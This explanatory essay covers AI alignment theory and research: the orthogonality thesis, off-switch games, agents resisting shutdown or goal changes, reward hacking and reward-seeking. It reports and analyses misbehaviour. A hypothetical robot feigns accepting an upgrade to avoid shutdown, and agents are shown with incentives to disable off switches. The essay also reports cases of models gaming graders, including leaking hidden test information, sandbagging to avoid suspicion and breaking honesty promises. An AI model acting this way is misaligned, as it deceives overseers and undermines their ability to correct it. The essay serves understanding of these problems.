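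Another reader suggested giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would judge this and where it would come from. The reader answered that other code, influenced by data, might write it in ways no human could follow. This fairly describes modern machine learning, but it gives no reason to expect that people would share the resulting standard of correctness.

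In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a more general claim, called the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal (a goal it has for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. For example, an extremely intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a stronger desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a philosopher who thinks it irrational to care only about sand can still accept the thesis. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't show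 that developers are likely to build the strange ones.

### Why an agent would protect its objective

Developers could rewrite the agent's utility function instead of arguing with it, but an agent that plans ahead has a reason to prevent this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. The agent judges the change by its present values and refuses, because the change would lead it to destroy what it now loves. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and notes that it applies only to final goals. An agent will readily change its subgoals when it learns something new.

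Suppose the owner offers the household robot a new program that would make it care about the floor instead of the camera image. The robot predicts that with the new program it would clean the floor, and its camera would see no dirt 80% of the time. With the old program it would tape over its lens, and its camera would see no dirt 95% of the time. The robot compares the two programs using its current objective, which scores only the image, so it turns down the upgrade even if it knows the upgrade would make the owner happier.

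Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and show this to others to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming more compassionate, or might change its goals because others care what those goals are.

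The last of these gives the owner some leverage. Suppose the robot believes there is a 1 in 5 chance that the owner will switch it off if it refuses the upgrade, and that it scores 0 if this happens. Refusing is then worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and accepting is worth 0.8, so the robot accepts. But it would do better still to pretend to accept, if it could avoid being caught.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind Omohundro's talk, states that such tendencies will appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The argument therefore does not rule out designing an agent that accepts correction.

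In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a superintelligence could know exactly what its designers meant and still have no reason to act on it. He was replying to critics who think a really intelligent AI would not need correcting, because an AI that couldn't tell making people happy from putting them all on a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. The designers have to write the AI's objective before it is superintelligent, so they can't use its understanding to help them write it.

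Telling the AI to adopt good values once it understands them doesn't avoid misspecification, because the designers must first define what it should look for. If that definition is slightly wrong, the AI will adopt the wrong values. Bensinger agrees that an AI programmed to care about its designers' true intentions would keep correcting itself, but nobody knew how to write that program.

### An agent that treats objections as evidence

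Bostrom suggests that people often let their own goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Designers could make an AI system similarly unsure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates Stuart Russell's three principles for doing this. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The objective is still fixed, but it refers to preferences the robot doesn't know, and people can give it evidence of what they are.

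Suppose such an agent has a plan that is worth 1 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, while doing nothing is worth 0. People say "stop" with probability 0.9 if the plan is bad and 0.1 if it is good. An agent that thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad hears someone say "stop". By Bayes' rule:

P(bad given "stop") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The expected value of continuing is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9, so the agent stops.

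If the agent was 99.9% sure that the plan was good, the result is different:

P(bad given "stop") = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) = 0.0089

Continuing is now worth about +0.90, so the agent continues. After the warning, it thinks the plan is about nine times as likely to be bad as it did before, but that probability is still below 1%.

If the figure of 99.9% is accurate, people should want the agent to continue. Out of a million such plans, 1,000 would be bad. People would object to 900 of the bad plans and 99,900 of the good ones. If the agent went ahead with every plan they objected to, it would gain 99,900 and lose 9,000. But if the agent is overconfident and half of its plans are actually bad, it will lose 8.9 on average each time it ignores an objection.

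Further objections help if they are independent. Each one divides the odds that the plan is good by nine, and the agent stops when the odds fall below 10 to 1. An agent that starts out 99.9% sure will stop after three objections, and one that starts with odds of a billion to one will stop after nine. But if the agent thinks people are all repeating the same mistake, the extra objections barely change the odds. No number of objections will stop an agent that is completely certain.

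### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study whether an uncertain agent would leave people able to stop it. In their model, a robot can act immediately, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead, or it can switch itself off. It can also announce what it wants to do and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

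If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, asking first is never worse than the alternatives. In an example from Russell, a robot named Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

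Waiting for the human's decision is worthwhile only because that decision depends on how good the action is. A robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. The human also has to judge well enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch. They prove that a robot that is certain of an action's value will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

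The people in the earlier example give the wrong signal 10% of the time. Treating their "stop" as an off switch gives these expected values:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act immediately | Announce and wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.05 | Do nothing (0) |
| 60% | −3.4 | 0.14 | Wait |
| 90% | −0.1 | 0.71 | Wait |
| 98% | 0.78 | 0.86 | Wait |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | Act immediately |

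The robot waits if it is between about 53% and 98.9% sure. If people never made mistakes, it would wait unless it were completely certain.

Designers could make the robot more willing to wait by making it less sure of itself, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the human wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this happens when the robot is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a serious mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty.

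In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows how easily the incentive to defer can disappear. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so that booking immediately is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself, Rob does better to book without asking.

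Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's opinion. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, provided it is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But deferring to Alice would also require Rob to give up the chance to overrule her. Neth argues that some agents might refuse even free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may want to avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly may want to avoid such evidence too. That doubt is reasonable, because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation.

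If Alice's answers are unreliable, Rob arguably shouldn't always follow them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that does exactly as they say. Neth accepts that ignoring Alice is sensible if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But with a bad prior, Rob might go ahead with a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. The game was supposed to make robots safe without requiring designers to write down the right objective, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

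### When the agent has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about people's preferences only from their decision to stop it or let it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide what to do. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopaedia of AI safety ideas, explains why a robot might do this.

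Suppose an AI system thinks people want one of two very different things, each with probability 0.5. These made-up values show its options when people are about to shut it down:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess which one people want and pursue it | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Pursue a compromise | 6 |
| Shut down, so that people pursue what they want, less skilfully | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out what people want, then pursue it | 10 |

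With only the first three options, the AI would let people shut it down. The fourth gives it a reason to resist because, although it is still uncertain, it expects to learn the answer later.

This would do no harm if the AI learned the right answer. As Arbital acknowledges, if designers knew how to define the AI's uncertainty so that enough evidence would lead it to what people really value, they could let it learn at any speed. But they want the off switch in case they get that definition wrong, and if they do, the AI will resist being switched off just as it would if they had given it a wrong objective directly.

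In an example from Yudkowsky, designers define human values by a formula that refers to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people do and say as evidence, so a warning that killing the cat is bad affects what it does. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that feeding people heroin is the best action according to the formula. When people shout "stop", this gives the AI no new evidence, because it already has all the information about brains that the formula requires.

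In the earlier calculation, people were nine times as likely to say "stop" to a bad plan as to a good one. Here they object because the plan is bad by their own values, while the AI is estimating whether it is good by the formula. If people would object equally often whether the plan was good or bad by the formula, hearing "stop" does not change the AI's odds that it is good.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. The AI has good reason to ask people about colours, but if every possibility it considers involves paperclips, no objection to paperclips can have any effect.

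Designers might try to keep the AI permanently uncertain. Yudkowsky replies that if no evidence can reduce its uncertainty, human warnings can't either, so the AI has no reason to listen to them. Making it extremely averse to risk could prevent it from ever acting. If the designers then turned the caution off in cases that looked safe, the AI's search would find any case they had misjudged.

### Did language models make values easier to specify?

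These worries are based on the assumption that designers will probably define human values wrongly. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made defining them correctly look easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. His main evidence was GPT-4, released that year.

The argument depends on the differences between understanding, specifying and caring. An AI understands its owner's values if it can predict what the owner would approve of. People have specified those values if they can consult a function that scores outcomes as the owner would. The AI cares about the values if they guide its plans. Understanding isn't enough for specification, because an AI that understood human values could lie about them or stay silent.

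Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never thought AI would fail to understand human values, and always expected it to be hard to make AI care about them. But he argues that they also expected specifying those values to be hard. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant, even when they hadn't said exactly that. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about doing good.

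Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence of what MIRI had expected. Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at a task like this.

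Yudkowsky's first reply was mostly about whether AI would understand people, which Barnett had said he wasn't disputing. Soares addressed Barnett's argument more directly. He said it isn't hard to work out that you should call for help if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. The hard part, he said, is to name something that would still be good if a superintelligence optimised for it, and people can't do that directly either. An AI could therefore match human judgement on ethical questions without having solved that harder problem.

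Soares thinks an indirect approach is probably best, in which the AI aims for whatever careful people would conclude after thinking for a long time. He doubts that a language model's imitation of a person could replace the people, because small flaws in how it reflected on its values might grow into large differences in what it concluded. Still, he thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

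Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger with the same question. The instruction to phone a stranger is very short, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. One of Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would know little about the decision and might be slower and less intelligent than the AI, while a language model could be part of the AI and share all its knowledge.

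One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI's researchers meant what people would value after much more thought, including arguments nobody has come up with yet. On this view, GPT-4 was good evidence about the first but little evidence about the second. Barnett answered that an AI built to do limited tasks wouldn't need the idealised version, and that Yudkowsky himself had recommended building that kind of AI first.

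Barnett seems to be right about the broom, and about much of the wish-granting device, since a model with GPT-4's judgement would have inferred that the user wanted their mother alive and unhurt. Soares's objection applies when an AI searches for the outcome that such a model rates highest. The model's ratings could be right for every outcome people ordinarily discuss but badly wrong for one that nobody has thought of, as with the spiked proxies of Cross and colleagues. So how reassuring GPT-4 should be depends largely on how hard anyone will search for outcomes that a model rates highly.

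### How far do written principles shape behaviour?

People also constantly tell language models how to behave, which is different from using the models' judgement. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that human requests are always underspecified, and that a competent listener either guesses correctly from the context or asks. Developers rely on a similar ability when they give a model written principles, whether they put the principles in its instructions or give them to AI judges and train the model on the judges' choices.

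Evidence from 2026 suggests that instructions can have large but uneven effects. The models in Shin's experiments obeyed some instructions far more reliably than others, though a single correction got an assistant to follow a procedure it had ignored.

Principles had a much weaker effect on sycophancy when Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied them through AI judges. For the values they picked at random, someone who read the principles might not have guessed even whether they would increase or reduce sycophancy. But the result comes from one small model, and those principles weren't written to control sycophancy.

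None of this shows that words changed what a model was trying to achieve. The assistant might only have learned from Shin's correction what the user would accept, which in the formula would be a change in P. A system that maximised approval would have responded in the same way. A better test would be whether a model keeps to a principle when breaking it would earn more approval and nobody would notice.

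An order also matters more to an agent that already cares somewhat about what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point in reply to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose argument about shutdown assumes that agents can be indifferent to whether they try to manipulate their own off switch. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent once someone has told it to shut down, because the order expresses a preference. The paper adds that developers would need to train a special aversion to tampering only if the agent were otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. The assumption that AI systems will care little about human preferences needs a defence, but so does the assumption that they will care, and good behaviour in ordinary use is only weak evidence for it.

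*The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make willingness to accept correction a stable trait. Goal preservation would then benefit people, because an agent that really valued being correctable would have the same reason to protect that value as Omohundro's book-lover has to keep loving books.

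## Do trained AI systems behave like maximisers of a proxy?

Developers make a chatbot by training a network to predict text, then adjusting it with rewards. They don't write down a utility function and attach a planner to it, so researchers have to infer from the chatbot's behaviour what it pursues, if anything. The theorems about proxies apply to such a system only if it acts at least roughly like a maximiser. Some theorists argue that any sufficiently capable system will act like one, however its developers made it, because an agent that doesn't will keep losing things it values.

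### Can anyone exploit an agent that isn't a maximiser?

The argument starts from the person who loses money by swapping A, B and C in a circle. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both suggested that a capable AI would avoid such losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the reasoning as three claims:

- For each of the four axioms behind expected utility, somebody could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades that ends in a certain loss.
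- Advanced AI won't accept such trades, because developers will put enormous effort into making it competent.
- Knowing that an AI acts like an expected-utility maximiser helps people predict what it will do.

Bales finds fault with all three. No one has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will never accept any risk of C for a chance of A. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk was 10% or one in a billion. That may look foolish, but it isn't a certain loss. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might do it on purpose. This gap in the argument is fairly easy to repair, for example by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption.

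The second claim has bigger problems. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and three directors who each have coherent preferences can produce a majority for X over Y, another for Y over Z and a third for Z over X. In theory, somebody could drain the company's funds by offering it a series of swaps. Yet companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits it or because voting has other advantages. To exploit an agent through its preferences, an adversary has to know those preferences and have the right things to trade. Lying to the agent would usually be easier. Bales adds that the effort of making an AI perfectly coherent could be better spent elsewhere, such as on improving its understanding of the stock market, and that exact maximisation can take an impractical amount of computation. More intelligence doesn't obviously bring more coherence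 either, since many animals seem to follow the axioms more closely than people do.

The risk of exploitation probably pushes AI systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations they encounter often, but nobody knows how close they get.

Even if we knew an AI was fully coherent, we could predict very little about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales therefore thinks that the goals an AI is likely to have, if any, sometimes matter more than how it makes decisions.

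These objections weaken the inference that a capable system is a maximiser, but they don't show that proxies are safe. The household robot compares only two plans when it tapes over its lens, so its preferences about everything else could be incoherent and it would still leave the floor dirty.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a rational agent needn't maximise expected utility, and concludes that developers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only within a task. A translation system, for instance, might prefer an accurate translation of a letter to a sloppy one without preferring a world that contains more translations. Such a system would have no reason to acquire resources for translating.

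Tan and colleagues apply the same criticism to models of people. Many methods for learning human preferences assume that people choose like the Boltzmann optimiser, which picks better options more often but not always. Tan and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes, hold values they can't always weigh against each other, and often construct a preference from reasons when asked for one. If so, true utility is itself a simplification, and a proxy could match it perfectly and still miss something people value. They would rather developers aim for the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant.

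A result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann applies to any attempt to infer goals from behaviour. Someone who competently pursues what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the reverse and always chooses the option they want least. Assuming that simpler explanations are more likely doesn't rule out the second description. An AI's behaviour therefore supports a claim about its goals only together with assumptions about how the AI works.

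### Reward as a trainer and reward as a goal

In 2022 Turner argued that training a model with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily give it the goal of getting high scores. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to high scores happen more often by strengthening some of the computations inside the model and weakening others, and none of them has to be about reward.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to grab trash. The robot might contain only a rule that runs a certain arm-moving routine when the trash detector fires near the centre of the picture. Reward made this rule influential, but the rule contains no reference to reward.

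Training the household robot on its camera score in a house with no tape could produce at least three different robots. One habitually wipes up whatever looks dirty, another has the goal of clean floors, and the third has the goal of clean camera images. They score the same until somebody leaves tape within reach, and then only the third has a reason to use it.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that a robot that games its score must be pursuing that score. If the robot sometimes got tape on its lens by accident during training, its score would rise, and training would strengthen the movements that caused this. Eventually it would tape over its lens every evening out of habit, without representing the score at all.

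A model can competently pursue something other than its reward, and so miss the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a real case, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A model can also exploit its reward without pursuing it.

### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

The best-known measurements of proxy failure in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores were the proxy, and the large model's score was the reference.

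The proxy score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the reference score with this formula:

R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gains run out sooner. When they instead sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the fit was R = d × (α − β × d), with different constants. The table uses the first formula with made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.4:

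| KL divergence | Reference score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | about 0 |

The language models were small by present standards. The reference was also a model, so the curve shows how one model's scores diverge from another's, and human ratings might have peaked earlier or later. The curve also isn't evidence of a goal, since Gans's three answers produce the same hump in an example where nothing has a goal.

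Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, chose a much worse proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no questions about law and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They tracked correctness separately with a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

During training the proxy climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7, and the true reward stayed near zero. This sounds as if the model learned nothing useful but did no worse than before. Its answers to 320 test questions show otherwise:

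| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong answers | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No usable answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The average true reward on this test works out at 0.10 before training and 0.035 after. A model that guesses and a model that doesn't answer both score close to zero, so the failure barely shows in the measure meant to reveal it. Unlike in Gao's experiment, true reward did not improve early in training, because this proxy had little to do with being right.

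Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is the best policy under their proxy. Much of the proof shows only that an answer adds no reward, and not answering scores higher if responses with answers tend to be shorter. In the experiment, though, answering did lower the reward, because the model could write at most 256 tokens, the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, and the answer had to come last. By the end of training, responses used all 256 tokens.

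The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or the length limit may have cut off its responses before they reached one. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell which, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but the 66% comes from only about 35 answers.

The trained model also wasn't a very good maximiser. The formula capped each of the three features at three standard deviations above the original model's average, so the highest possible score was 6. The original model hardly ever cited a case or used jargon, so a response probably needed only a handful of citations and legal terms to score above 5. But the trained model averaged 0.6 citations per response. Length changed most, even though it had the smallest weight in the formula. An expected-utility maximiser with this proxy would have filled every response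 with case names. Training, which penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, instead seems to have amplified what the model could already do easily.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort such failures by what the model exploits. It may exaggerate surface features, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit weaknesses in its grader, or tamper with the tests and tools around the task. A model can pad a legal answer without any notion of a grader, but Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding simple tricks can teach it a more general strategy, in which it treats the evaluator as separate from the task and tries to satisfy the evaluator.

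### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for this strategy directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Changing those beliefs should change how a reward-seeking model behaves, but it would not change the behaviour of a robot that only has a habit of cleaning.

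The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,000 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing a piece of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat them as false or detect that it was being tested. They also left out any description of AI models acting on these preferences, since the copies might have imitated it. They then gave both copies programming tasks and compared the results.

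The conflict between grader and users is essential because, without it, a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the grader to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style.

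To check the method, researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The results changed comparatively little between versions when neither party in the conflict was the grader, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

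In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| What the documents said | Earlier version broke its promise | Later version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task | 24% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first row as in the second for the earlier version, and about 68 times as high for the later version. The later version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

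This is much better evidence of a goal than a rising score, because the two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them. It counts against the view that reward produces only habits. It doesn't refute Turner, who claimed only that a model needn't come to care about reward.

The models tested were intermediate versions without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and those about everyone else. Their definition also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as preventing developers from modifying it. The two would probably behave very differently once the grader no longer had power over them.

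The effect may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from the original model in too many ways for this to show why the results differed.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that spending a fixed amount of computing power on more varied tasks will favour strategies that work across many of them, such as trying to please the grader.

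A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice rounds, divided equally among its training environments. It can learn a separate trick for each environment, which scores n/(n + 10) after n rounds there. Or it can learn to work out what graders check for, which is useful in every environment and scores 0.8 × N/(N + 100) after N rounds in total across all environments.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Score with local tricks | Score from studying the grader |
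|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 37 | 27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

A model trained in a few environments has time to master each one, but with a thousand it gets enough practice to become good only at the general strategy.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and more complex toy model, gives a similar result. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The kind that scores higher becomes more common, and the simulated agent improves at each kind with practice. What it learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In simulations, more varied environments led to more reward-seeking, as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as skills specific to one environment. The rarer such reasoning was at the start, the more environments were needed for it to become dominant.

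The post warns against taking its details seriously. It assumes, for instance, that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. One commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward also takes effort, and that a model might do better to spend it on the task.

A more basic limitation is that doing what the user asked for also works everywhere, as pleasing the grader does. If graders never made mistakes, both strategies would earn the same reward, and variety wouldn't favour either. But if graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, even a small advantage can be enough to make pleasing the grader the more common strategy, given enough training. Suppose following the user scores 0.90 on average and following the grader scores 0.95. If each round of training made both strategies more common in proportion to their rewards, a grader-following strategy that began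 in 1% of responses would be in the majority after about 85 rounds.

The o3 results are consistent with this explanation but don't test the prediction about task variety. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from a single training run, but a proper test would keep the amount of training the same and change only the mix of tasks.

### Cheating by recent models

Publicly released models also exploit their graders. Højmark and colleagues summarise the evidence up to mid-2026. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Training therefore hadn't removed the behaviour by the time of release. The comparison with other models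 is less reliable, because it covers only the cheating that METR detected.

In a case described in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple maximiser of the test score would have submitted the perfect solution. The model's reasoning included what a person might conclude from the score, which looks more like planning than habit. But human-written text contains many examples of cheats taking the same precaution, so the model could also have learned the pattern from them.

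A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it is seeking reward. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Good behaviour in such tests is hard to interpret too. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. That choice is evidence of reward-seeking, but it could be mistaken for evidence against it.

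Researchers have therefore begun to examine models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's own reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over the course of training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

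That last experiment shows that Fable 5 used its representation of the grader to earn reward. A model that aimed to maximise reward would do this, but so would one that aimed to do the task as intended and used the likely marking scheme to interpret vague instructions.

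## Can the harm be limited by optimising less or correcting the proxy?

Developers can correct a bad proxy when its faults appear, or optimise it less, even if they don't know whether the system trained on it has goals. Goldilocks' law suggests that a poor proxy can be useful at the right level of optimisation pressure, but it gives no way of finding that level.

### Changing the proxy along the way

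Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a designer who checks on the agent at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. These checks aren't enough by themselves, because an agent can raise its proxy by destroying a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and it could do this between any two checks. In the worst case, the designer's best move is to switch the agent off immediately.

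They therefore assume an agent that wastes nothing. If its proxy covers the features with the highest sensitivity (the true utility gained per unit of resource), small increases in the proxy also raise true utility. The designer has to replace the proxy before the world has changed much, because sensitivities change as the agent works.

Suppose the agent also leaves every feature outside its proxy unchanged. At each check, the designer gives it a proxy with only two features, the most sensitive and the least sensitive, weighted as they are in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, assuming compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

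In their website example, a fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement took true utility from 16 to 14.1. Here the agent finishes optimising each two-feature proxy before it gets the next:

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue, well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement, diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
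| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that designers would have to measure the things they were using a proxy to avoid measuring. The first proxy in the table includes well-being, which the firm had left out because it was hard to measure. To pick the two features, designers need to know every feature's sensitivity, and therefore how true utility responds to each. They also have to ensure that the agent leaves the other features alone, which is difficult if they can't measure those features.

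The scheme at least spares designers from writing down true utility all at once. Comparing two features near the present state is easier than ranking every possible world, though designers would have to do it repeatedly.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires much less. Designers build the best proxy they can, let the agent maximise it, and stop the agent when things get worse. Then they try to build a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. However, the method doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, or even improving on the starting point, since the agent's first changes may be harmful.

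It can be hard to judge even whether true utility is rising or falling. Harm may appear long after the decisions that caused it, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the agent is helping. On the worst route through the website example, true utility drops early and then rises steadily, so designers who first checked after the drop would see improvement and let the agent continue. The rule also assumes that the agent lets itself be switched off.

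Neth mentions using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them, but this doesn't protect a feature that none of them measures.

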